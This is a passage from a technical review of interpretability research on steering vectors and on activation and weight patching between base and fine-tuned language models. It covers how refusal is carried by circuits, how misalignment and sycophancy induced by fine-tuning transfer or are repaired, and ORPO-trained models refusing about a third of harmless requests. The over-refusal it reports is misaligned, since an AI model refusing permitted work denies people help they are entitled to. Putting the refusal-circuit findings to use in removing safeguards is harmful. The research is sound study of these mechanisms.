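In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer, one to make desired answers probable and the other to make them more probable than undesired ones. The three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42.

Their circuits were nevertheless nearly the same. When the researchers compared smaller circuits with larger ones, the larger circuit consistently contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's connections. The largest circuits in this comparison contained about 14% of all connections, so a random circuit of that size would contain only about 14% of a smaller one. The circuits were also interchangeable, in that most of the effect remained when the researchers steered with one vector and kept only the circuit found for another. A random circuit of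 twice the size preserved less than 10% of the effect.

Vectors with a low cosine similarity can work through the same components if those components respond only to the part the vectors share. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.10. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, the two vectors have the same effect.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of such a shared part. They used gradients to estimate which entries of each vector mattered, and zeroed the others. Most of the steering effect survived with about 85% of the entries zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. When entries in Gemma were zeroed at random, most of the effect survived only up to about 40%. The remaining entries also overlapped across the three kinds of vector more than expected by chance.

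However, two features of the experiment made agreement more likely. All three vectors were added at the same layer, so the same later components were available to carry their effects. Some of the answers used to train the two learned vectors also came from a model steered with the difference-in-means vector. Sinii and colleagues' results on reasoning vectors suggest that steering at different layers can rely on different mechanisms, so the refusal circuits might overlap less if the vectors were added at different layers.

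### Freezing attention patterns and values

The most important connections in the refusal circuits mostly bypassed the attention heads' QK circuits. In Gemma, none of the top 100 led to a query or key. In Llama and Qwen, queries and keys received 7.5% of the top 1,000 connections and 5.8% of the top 1,500. MLPs received more than half of the top connections in both models, and values received 32% in Llama and 24% in Qwen.

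The complete circuits are less one-sided, with connections to queries making up 35% of Llama's circuit and 37% of Qwen's. Both shares are still lower than chance would give, since these connections account for 58% and 65% of all those available. The vector does affect the queries, but the importance scores suggest that these changes have little influence on the answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by freezing the attention patterns. At each step of generation, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far and stored its attention weights. They then ran the steered model on the same text, using the stored weights in every layer, to choose the next token. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution, first from the inputs to the value matrices and then from the inputs to the MLPs.

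| Intervention during steering | Average loss, in percentage points | Range over models and prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns frozen | 8.83 | 3–15 |
| Values frozen | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| Direct contribution to values removed | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| Direct contribution to MLPs removed | 45.17 | 23–76 |

These losses, which the paper gives as percentages, are differences in percentage points. Full steering shifted the measure of refusal by about 89 points on average, so freezing the attention patterns removed about a tenth of the effect and freezing the values removed about 70%. The losses add up to more than the whole effect because the interventions overlap. For instance, changing a head's values also changes the input of every later MLP.

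The frozen attention weights came from running the unsteered model on text the steered model had written. If the answer already contained "I cannot", both runs could attend to those words. The experiment therefore shows that the vector mostly does not need to change attention patterns to cause refusal, but attention to the words already written may still matter.

### The steering value vector

The theory of value and query updates suggests why the attention patterns matter so little. Adding the same vector to all of a head's values shifts its output in a fixed direction. Cheng and colleagues show that the direction stays fixed even with the normalisation step before attention, which earlier derivations left out.

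Let s be the steering vector, α its strength, and h_j the rest of the residual stream at token j in some later layer. The normalisation divides h_j + αs by a number r_j, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight from a vector γ. If A_ij is the attention weight from position i to token j, the head adds

o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V [γ ⊙ (h_j + αs)] / r_j

to the residual stream. Separating the two terms in the square brackets gives

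o_i = Σ_j (A_ij / r_j) W_O W_V (γ ⊙ h_j) + α c_i W_O W_V (γ ⊙ s)

where c_i = Σ_j A_ij / r_j is a single positive number. The product W_O W_V (γ ⊙ s) is the head's steering value vector. It depends on the head and the steering vector but not on the text, which affects only the strength c_i.

The attention pattern can therefore change the size of this contribution but not its direction. Suppose the text has two tokens, with r equal to 1 and 2. If the head attends to them equally, c_i is 0.75. If it gives the first token 90% of its attention, c_i is 0.95. When all the tokens have the same r, the pattern makes no difference, because the attention weights sum to one.

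The formula covers only the direct contribution of s. Freezing the values also blocks indirect contributions, which arise because earlier steered components have changed h_j. Removing the direct contribution caused a loss of 47 points, 73% of the 64-point loss from freezing the values completely, so most of what passes through the values appears to be direct.

The logit lens can translate each steering value vector into tokens because the vector is written to the residual stream. In Gemma, the steering value vector for head 1 in layer 16 gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". These readings came from a steering vector trained to make desired answers probable. When the researchers applied the lens directly to that steering vector, they got only unrelated fragments such as "httphttps". Llama's difference-in-means vector was also unreadable until they separated it by head. Head 6 in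 layer 17 of Gemma opposed refusal, and its steering value vector gave words related to harm only after they reversed its sign.

The researchers selected the displayed words by hand from each head's top 20 tokens, and the full lists contain a lot of noise. The lens also skips the later layers. The ablation shows that the steering value vectors matter as a group, but nobody has tested whether a head whose top tokens suggest "forbidding" causes refusal by raising the scores of such words.

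All these results concern refusal and use one steering layer per model, which Cheng and colleagues chose because the difference-in-means vector worked best there. They did not establish what the MLPs compute, although removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs did almost as much damage as removing the steering value vectors.

### Steering that works through attention patterns

The penultimate-layer reasoning vector that Sinii and colleagues traced in Qwen also worked largely without changing attention patterns, but other interventions depend on changing them. *Don't Lose Focus* adds vectors to the queries alone, so they can directly change only the attention pattern. When the researchers removed the parts of a truthfulness vector that most affected the pattern, steering largely stopped working, even though the directions they removed accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys.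 A more selective method, which protected attention to the tokens a head relied on most, kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to other abilities five- to sevenfold.

In another case, an edit to the residual stream acts mainly through attention patterns. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times. One such model is Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters. In one task, Ouro reads sentences describing how a letter passes from person to person and has to say who holds it after a given number of transfers. The researchers first fine-tuned Ouro on up to four transfers. They then froze its weights and trained a linear map that changed the residual stream between loops, so that the model could answer questions with eight transfers.

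With the map, Ouro answered 251 of 256 questions correctly, and without it none. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the steered values gave none. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run reduced the score to zero. The patterns of these heads were therefore necessary for the effect and sufficient for almost all of it. The same test gave a weaker result in small models trained to follow paths through a graph. Steered patterns raised the unsteered models' accuracy from 39% to 62%, compared with almost 100% under full steering.

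The task probably explains part of the difference from refusal. To name the person who holds the letter, a head has to read from the right sentence, whereas a steered model can refuse without finding any particular information in the prompt. But Wu and colleagues' map is also a different kind of intervention, an activation adapter, which can change different tokens in different ways. An adapter can make one sentence's key stand out, which is much harder for a fixed vector added to all tokens. Testing a fixed vector on the letter task, or an adapter on refusal, would help separate the two explanations.

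### An edit that the model computes from

Knowing which components carry an effect does not show what the edited activation represents. The edit might change information the model uses later, like changing a number halfway through a calculation, or it might push later layers towards a certain answer without changing that information. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first built a case where an edit does change the information the model uses, then compared steering vectors with it.

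The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with LoRA on sequences of moves. Each move changes a state made up of a visible part, which has four possible values, and a hidden bit. Only the hidden bit depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to track it move by move. The researchers used two sets of rules, called Q8 and D8 after the mathematical groups that define them. For example, making the move T twice from the starting state returns to that state in D8 but flips the hidden bit in Q8. During training, the model learned to write out the state after every move.

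The researchers then edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the model had written the current hidden bit. They left the printed token unchanged. The edit was

z′ = z + Π_U(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where z is the activation, μ(s) is the average activation for the current state s, and s̃ is the state with the same visible part and the opposite bit. Π_U keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a particular 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues call this subspace a register, by analogy with the small stores of working values in a computer's processor.

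If the model uses the register as its record of the state, then after the register is edited, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and 91% under the D8 rules. After edits of the same rank outside the register, it did so in about 2% of cases, because it continued correctly from the original state. Replacing the whole activation at that token worked no better than editing the register.

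The move-swap control tested whether the edit simply favoured one answer, which could also produce high agreement. The researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move, using cases where the two moves lead to different hidden bits. The score was how often the prediction matched the result of the move in the prompt, minus how often it matched the result of the other move. An edit that always pushed towards the same answer would score zero. The scores were 0.57 for Q8 and 0.68 for D8.

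In another control, they inserted an activation from a real sequence that had continued differently. The model followed the move in the current prompt 80% of the time under Q8 and 90% under D8. In the remaining cases, it followed the continuation from the activation's original sequence. The model therefore used the inserted activation as a state to compute from.

The model's success on the editing test came from training it to write out its states. The original model stayed at chance, as did a copy trained on the same sequences to give only the final answer. The results were at least as strong in Mistral 7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

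In the main tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also let the Qwen model write its own states and kept only the cases where these were correct up to the edit. In those cases, agreement was 90% under D8 but only 66% under Q8, below the 70% threshold for success they had set in advance.

Attention carried the edited value forward. Under Q8, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the position that predicts the next one, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under D8, blocking any single connection removed no more than about a quarter of the effect, and blocking a set of four removed 69%.

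The register edit is itself a difference in means, added at one layer and one token. Adding a vector to the residual stream can therefore change the state a model computes from. The remaining question is whether commonly used steering vectors do this.

### A function vector compared with the register

Shih and colleagues compared the register edit with function vectors, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced as sums of average attention-head outputs. For the Q8 task, they used the five heads that most increased the probability of the correct next state. They summed these heads' average outputs separately for each value of the hidden bit, subtracted one sum from the other, and added eight times the difference at the same layer and token as the register edit. This produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the register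 edit.

The function vector and the register edit had comparable success on the task, but they made quite different local changes to the residual stream. The function vector's update was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254. Only 5.7 to 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the register subspace.

These figures don't show that the function vector works without the register. The register subspace has 16 of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 0.4% of its energy there, far less than the function vector has. The function vector's component along the register edit is also about half as long as the edit itself (the length ratio times the cosine similarity, 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56). The part of the vector in the register could be responsible for some of its effect. Removing that part and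 steering with the rest would test this. Later layers could also convert more of the vector into the register, as Shih and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing steering with a natural activation

Most tasks have no known register to compare a vector with, so Shih and colleagues tested whether a function vector recreates the activation the model produces at the same place when it does the task normally. They used Qwen2.5 7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate words from English into Spanish. For each task, they wrote prompts with ten correct examples and shuffled versions that paired the same answers with the wrong words, so "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro".

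They intervened in several ways at the final token of the shuffled prompt and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. For reference, they replaced the activation with the one from the correct prompt at the tested layer and every later layer. This raised the relative log-probability by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, multiplying the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 80 and 14. The table gives the other effects as fractions of this gain, averaged over 64 new prompts per model.

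| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, tested layer and all later layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct-prompt activation, tested layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its effective strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
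| Average natural change, enlarged in the same way | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for the other task, at the same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, at the same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Transplanting the natural activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The function vector worked much better, but its length was 77 times the median difference between the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama. When the researchers shortened it to match this natural difference, it had almost no effect. So at the tested layer, the vector does not work by recreating the model's normal activation.

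The lower half of the table shows that size alone is not enough either. In Llama, only the right function vector clearly helped, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, three other directions derived from the model's activations, including the one built for translation, worked about as well as the function vector. A random direction had about a third of the function vector's effect. The tests used different tasks, layers and strengths in the two models, so the contrast may not reflect a general difference between them.

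Although the transplant failed, the vector could still resemble something the model normally computes in later layers. The transplant replaced only the final token's activation, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples from the earlier tokens. The tested layers, 7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama, also come before all the attention heads that supplied the function vectors, so the natural activation there may have contained little information about the task.

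Transplants at a single layer can work in other settings. Da Silva and colleagues' task vectors also replace the residual stream at one layer, and they worked well in about a third of model-task combinations. Those researchers used prompts without misleading examples and searched for the best layer. Shih and colleagues tested one task, and in each model they used one layer, chosen because the function vector worked well there. Their result is a clear counterexample to the idea that successful steering must restore a natural activation, but it can't be used to estimate how often steering restores one.

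Two further experiments tested what the vector does after it is added. In the first, the researchers added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. Across 14 vectors and four tasks, the task-specific effect survived only if they waited to subtract the vector until layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or layers 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. The vector therefore seems to have to remain in the residual stream for most of the network. If the early layers had quickly converted it into a lasting record of the task, the effect should have survived an earlier subtraction.

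In the other experiment, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The steering effect did not switch to the new label after the swap, and part of it stayed with the same literal label, so the vector is not a general signal for "the correct answer".

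### A definite circuit without a natural state

The findings of Cheng and colleagues and of Shih and colleagues are compatible because the two groups tested different things. The refusal experiments identified connections that carry a vector's effect, and those connections may respond to the vector even if the model would never produce it. The function vector experiments tested whether the intervention restored a normal activation but did not trace a circuit. A steering vector can therefore depend on a specific set of heads and MLPs while putting the model in a state it would not have reached by itself.

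In the register experiments, the edited bit acted as a genuine state under both sets of rules, but it travelled mainly through one attention connection in Q8 and through several in D8. We can therefore infer little about what an activation represents from how concentrated its circuit is.

Not all steering uses vectors as large as those in the function-vector experiments. Cheng and colleagues used a strength of 1, so their difference-in-means vector was exactly as long as the difference between the two average activations. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), such a vector is usually shorter than the individual differences it averages, because parts that point in different directions cancel out. In the data sets where steering worked worst, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the vector.

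Even a vector of natural length may not produce a natural activation. Cheng and colleagues measured the difference at one position after the request but added it at every token, including tokens where the model would normally show no such difference. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that adding a difference-in-means vector almost always produces activations that no prompt could have produced exactly. Such an activation can still be extremely close to a natural one.

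The distance can affect the output, though. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two ways of steering a model between answers to questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activation in a straight line produced outputs unlike the model's normal ones. The outputs were more natural when steering followed the curved surface on which the model's natural activations lie.

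In the brevity example, the equivalent of a register edit would be changing the model's record of how many points it has left to make. If the edit set that number to one, the model should write the most important remaining point and stop. Which point it writes should depend on the question, just as the next state depended on the move. A vector that raised the score of the end-of-answer token could produce equally short answers, and patching might reveal a clear circuit for it, but the model might stop before reaching the main point.

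Neither group ran the same tests on a fine-tuned model with the same behaviour. For refusal, they could compare the steering circuit with the circuits that different training methods produce, and with the one the original model uses to refuse a harmful request without steering. If the steering circuit preserved most of the effect in those cases too, the vector would be working through the circuit the model normally uses to refuse. A natural-activation test at the same layer could then show whether the vector also restores the usual state.

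## Patching between base and fine-tuned models

Unlike steering, fine-tuning adds no vector that researchers can follow through the model, so they trace the fine-tuned model's behaviour by patching activations between it and the base model. Patching an activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether that activation can produce the behaviour. Patching the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model tests whether restoring it removes the behaviour.

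The copied activation is F′(h′), where F is the component's function, h is its input and the primes mark the fine-tuned model. It therefore reflects changes in the input as well as in the weights. Suppose a head doubles its input in both models, but fine-tuning changes an earlier MLP so that the head's input rises from 1 to 3. The head's output then rises from 2 to 6, and patching the head transfers the whole increase even though fine-tuning did not change the head's weights.

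Researchers can also copy the whole residual stream. If they do so at every token after layer 20, the patched run consists of the first 20 layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer's states at a time between a base model and one tuned on human preferences, and measures

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one. A large effect at layer 20 means that the receiving model's later layers can use the copied state. It doesn't mean that layer 20 produced the change.

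Patched hybrids usually work because both models started from the same weights, but they can behave like neither model. *Represented but misread* (2026) patches between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. In Apertus, copying some of the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at layer 12 moved the base model's score to −0.48, whereas the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. A patch that overshoots like this has both transferred something to the base model and disturbed it.

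### The entity-tracking study

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to explain why training on arithmetic had also made Llama 7B better at keeping track of objects. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F") and ended with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Llama answered 66% of the prompts correctly. Two versions trained on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning, reached 82%.

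The researchers first used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama. Some of these heads find the position of the right object in the list, others pass the position on to the last token, and a final group uses it to attend to the object and copy its name. To see whether the fine-tuned models used the same circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages and left the MLPs intact. The 72 heads then gave 73% accuracy in Goat and 72% in FLoat, which is 89% and 88% of the full models' accuracy. Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero.

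Those percentages include what the base model could already do. Arithmetic training added 16 points. With only the original 72 heads, Goat kept 7 of those points and FLoat kept 6. Searching for circuits in the fine-tuned models from scratch turned up 175 heads, including most of the original 72. So the original circuit was still there and did the same job, but more than half of the improvement depended on heads outside it.

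They then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Copying from the final group, which fetches the object's name, raised Llama to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy. This is causal evidence, but it does little to show where the improvement arose, because these heads write the answer, and copying their outputs gives Llama an answer the fine-tuned model has already found. The result for the group that passes on the position is more informative. Copying that group's outputs also raised accuracy substantially, and Llama's own heads still had to use the position to find the object.

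Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. They tested only one task, and they patched in only one direction, so they didn't find out whether patching base activations into the fine-tuned model would remove the gain.

### Habits transfer more easily than skills

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested patching in both directions on 12 behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A model's KV cache holds the keys and values that its attention layers have computed for earlier tokens. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache. Swapping the cache therefore shows whether a behaviour comes from how the model processes the prompt or from how it writes the answer.

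The researchers trained each behaviour with LoRA. They then generated the base model's answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model's answer using the base model's cache. The table groups the behaviours by result.

| | Fine-tuned model loses the behaviour with the base cache | Fine-tuned model keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model gains the behaviour from the fine-tuned cache** | Answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step (Qwen), misalignment, sycophancy | Reasoning step by step (Llama) |
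| **Base model does not gain it** | Misalignment on Qwen, if the patch omits the last prompt token | Extracting records as JSON, parsing sentences, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

The grouping is approximate. On Qwen2.5 7B, the lowercase habit moved only about halfway in either direction. Misalignment rates were also low to begin with. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer.

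The failure to transfer skills is compatible with the entity-tracking result because the two experiments patched different activations. Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs at the last token, where the model produces its answer. A patch to the cache of earlier tokens doesn't include those outputs, so a skill can transfer between models through the first kind of patch but not the second.

Most of the transferred effect came from a few positions, mainly in the system prompt and in the template tokens that separate the user's message from the answer. These tokens are identical in every training example, so training can attach a behaviour to them whatever the question. *Represented but misread* found something similar in OLMo 2. Patching activations on the text the model had to read did not transfer the difference between the two versions at any of the 12 layers tested, but patching activations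 after the text did. At layer 12, this moved the base model's score from −0.12 to −0.50, exactly the fine-tuned model's score. At layer 14, the reverse patch moved the fine-tuned model's score to −0.02.

Loos and Eberle also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that closely resembles the brevity example. Zhao's team fine-tuned a model to give terse answers, then replaced its cache with the base model's at every position before the user's question. The model went back to writing long answers. Its terseness therefore depended on activations computed before it read the question, as we would expect if fine-tuning had put something like a fixed instruction into the opening tokens.

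Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA may act like learned steering in such cases, but they didn't test a steering vector. The result also depends partly on how the models were trained. At higher learning rates or with full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache, and either the cache or the changed weights could produce the habits.

A model's behaviour can also depend partly on the text it writes. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) swapped written reasoning about addition problems between three successive training stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. All three stages answered more accurately after reading the final stage's reasoning, and any given text helped them about equally. The last stage of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, therefore improved the reasoning the model wrote more than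 its ability to use that reasoning.

### Where training acts and where its effect appears

Patching does not necessarily work best on the components that training changed. An exploratory 2026 forum post by a single author examined a version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that gave harmful medical advice. According to the post, the harmful behaviour came from a LoRA adapter on the MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream. The author wanted to find a small set of components that would repair the model when their activations were replaced with those from the clean version.

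The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLPs. The author shortlisted 200 of these units by how much the adapter had changed them, then copied each one's activation from the clean model and checked whether this made safe answers to multiple-choice questions more likely. The author then added the best units to a set one at a time, as long as the set kept improving and the model's score on science questions didn't fall too far. The final set had 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. A language model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which version had produced them.

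| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful model with 17 heads from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Harmful model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Harmful model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

An adapter on an MLP can make attention heads important without changing their weights. The MLP writes something new to the residual stream, and later heads read it and pass its effects to other tokens and layers. Restoring the heads' base outputs interrupts this process, even though the altered MLP is still in place. This explanation requires at least one altered MLP in an earlier layer than the repairing heads, because the two models' activations on the same text are identical up to the first altered layer.

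However, the post doesn't explain how a ranking by weight change put 17 heads on the shortlist. An adapter confined to an MLP matrix changes no head's weights, so every altered MLP slice should rank ahead of every head. If the adapter also changed attention weights, the result would be weaker evidence about the distance between the edit and its effect.

The numbers come from one training run per model and a small set of questions, so the author asks readers to treat them as a worked example. Copying the heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions, so part of the repair may have been a general push towards correct answers. The method worked less completely on Llama 3.1 8B. It raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model, and did so only after the author loosened a setting in the search. The author doubts that the method would work after full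 fine-tuning.

To make the clean model harmful, the author added a single direction, the average difference between the two models. The post doesn't report copying the same heads from the harmful model into the clean one. Adding the direction reduced the clean model's preference for safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 after adding a random direction and 14 with no change. Logits alone can therefore give a misleading picture of how a model will behave. In the cache experiments, a larger set of activations did install some harmful behaviour, so this result doesn't show that installing it is impossible.

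#### Patching weights instead of activations

Copying weights locates an edit more directly. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts one unit's fine-tuned weights into the base model, so that the unit computes F′(h) rather than F′(h′). Patching a head that only passes on changes from earlier layers has no effect, because its input still comes from the base model.

They compared activation patching with weight patching in pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were formatting instructions, such as writing only in capitals. For each patch, they measured how far it moved the base model's activation towards a direction associated with following the instruction. Activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified MLP neurons in the early layers.

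On the capitals task, disabling a few of the highest-ranked heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it in the base model. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers also traced the inputs of the top 20 heads backwards, and on average about 35% of the neurons this identified had also been found by weight patching. This is consistent with early MLPs creating the signal and later heads collecting it. However, the heads may have recovered less partly because the researchers copied only their query and output weights, leaving out any changes to the key and value weights. In Zuo and colleagues' LoRA experiments, value updates had the largest effect of the three types tested.

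#### Replacing activations one layer at a time

Adila used cross-model patches to test whether changes in attention survive the MLP that follows. At one layer at a time, the test replaced the base model's activation before the MLP with the fine-tuned model's, using multiple-choice questions from Winogrande. The measure was

ΔKL = KL(patched ‖ fine-tuned) − KL(base ‖ fine-tuned)

where KL measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. A negative value means that the patch brought the base model closer to the fine-tuned one. Llama moved closer at many layers, especially in the middle of the network and at the tokens that give the answer. Gemma hardly responded after the first layer. When the test replaced the activation after the MLP instead, Gemma's middle layers responded too.

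Adila concluded that something inside Gemma's MLPs weakens the signal. The first suspected cause was that the two models use different nonlinear functions in their MLPs, but the terms through which those functions scale the signal had similar sizes in both models. The cause is still unknown.

Another possible explanation for the results is that fine-tuning changed Gemma mainly through its MLP weights. An activation inserted before the MLP passes through the base model's MLP weights, whereas one inserted after it already includes the fine-tuned MLP's output. If this explanation is right, only the later patch would transfer the change, even if nothing blocked the earlier one. Patching the MLP's weights and its input separately, and then together, would help to distinguish these explanations.

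### How training methods shape refusal

Different training methods can teach the same behaviour through different components. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second also included written reasoning before each safety decision. The third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

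The researchers patched between prompts within each trained model, not between models. Using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they replaced activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless one and measured how much the preference for refusing fell. A score of 1 means the patch removed that preference completely, and a negative score means the component had been suppressing refusal. They first patched whole layers, then used attribution patching to select heads in the five layers with the largest effects, and then patched those heads and the MLPs individually.

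| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | With written reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Head 25 in layer 30 holds refusal back (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 promotes refusal (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | All tested components promote refusal to a similar degree | MLP in layer 39 holds refusal back (−0.44), and the heads have little effect | Similar to supervised fine-tuning |
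| Qwen3 8B | Late MLPs promote refusal | MLP in layer 31 holds refusal back (−0.36) | Late MLPs promote refusal (up to +0.48) |

Training with written reasoning differed most from the other methods in all three models. The difference-in-means directions for refusal fit this pattern, since those from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The results also depended on the base model. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. In Llama, head 25 suppressed refusal under all three, with scores of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15. The head's role probably came from the base model, since three separate training runs are unlikely to have produced it by chance, but the researchers didn't trace refusal in the base model.

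The comparison has several weaknesses. Replacing the residual stream near the output transfers a nearly finished prediction, so late layers score highly almost automatically. Choosing the five highest-scoring layers therefore favours the end of the network and can miss earlier components that detect harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts and ORPO used a different set of 11,179, so some differences between them could come from the data. The Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning generate reasoning text before they refuse, which makes their refusals harder to compare with immediate ones. In Gemma, the rankings of components for supervised fine-tuning and ORPO changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts.

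#### Response to steering

Nguyen and colleagues then added refusal directions to the trained models. In the supervised version of Llama, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero at a strength of 10, and the other two Llama versions lost nearly all their accuracy too. Gemma's accuracy stayed almost constant, and Qwen's depended on which layers the researchers steered. The researchers attribute Llama's drop to an overlap between refusal and general knowledge. However, they didn't adjust the steering to have an equal effect on each model, which could also explain part of the difference.

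Steering worked better at the layers where the refusal direction was largest than at those where patching had the largest effect. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering towards refusal at layers 22 to 26 reduced harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the top layers for patching, most of which were near the output. A vector added earlier can affect more of the layers that follow, so the best layer for patching isn't necessarily the best for steering. Steering single heads was unreliable. It made Llama's output repetitive, and it had little effect on the supervised version of Gemma, perhaps because other components compensated.

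The ORPO models were generally the most robust to adversarial requests, but they also refused about a third of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. No method did well on every measure. The researchers connect each model's weaknesses to its refusal circuit, but their evidence is a correlation across nine trained models. They didn't change a circuit to see whether the weakness changed with it.

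### New circuits or existing ones

If patching an activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model produces the fine-tuned behaviour, the base model's later components must already be able to use that activation, but the components that produced it may be new. Suppose fine-tuning created a head in layer 10 that estimates how many points an answer needs, and the base model already had later heads that could act on such an estimate. Patching the activation at layer 20 would make the base model's answers brief, which could wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had only redirected an existing mechanism.

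Similarly, successfully removing a fine-tuned behaviour shows only that the behaviour depends on the changed activation and that the model can still produce something like the original behaviour without it. The original mechanism could have survived beside a new one, or training could have redirected it. To tell which happened, researchers have to check what the components do in both models. Prakash and colleagues did this when they tested whether heads in the entity-tracking circuit still carried positions and object names.

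The activation changes that improve a model may also differ from the ones researchers expect. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a model whose fine-tuning improved its accuracy and left a recognisable periodic structure in its activations. Copying the coordinates of that structure into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a low-dimensional part of the difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%. The base model's later layers could evidently use what fine-tuning had added, but most of it lay outside the periodic structure.

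Failed patches are even harder to interpret. In the addition experiments, Dalton could read the carried digit from the model's activations about equally well after the first and last stages of training. But when Dalton replaced the activations at the chosen layer and tokens with those from a problem with the opposite carry, the model didn't give the expected answer on any of the 64 test pairs. The information may have been spread over other places, or the model may not have used it in that form. Similarly, JSON extraction didn't pass through the KV cache, but fine-tuning could have adjusted existing components that act only while the model writes, rather than building a new circuit.

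The evidence for reuse is strongest for habits such as answering in German, because the base model could produce them with its own weights when given the fine-tuned model's cache. The evidence is mixed for skills, because the original entity-tracking circuit survived fine-tuning but the fine-tuned circuits had about a hundred more heads. Those heads were also in the base model, where they may have served other functions or contributed too weakly to be detected, so fine-tuning may only have added them to this circuit.

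A steering vector can only use components that the model already has. The most promising behaviors for finding a mechanism shared by steering and fine-tuning are therefore those that the base model shows when given a fine-tuned model's cache. For terseness, researchers could restore the base model's cache for the text before the user's question in both a steered and a fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model became wordy again, the two would depend on different parts of the text, even if their answers had been equally short before.

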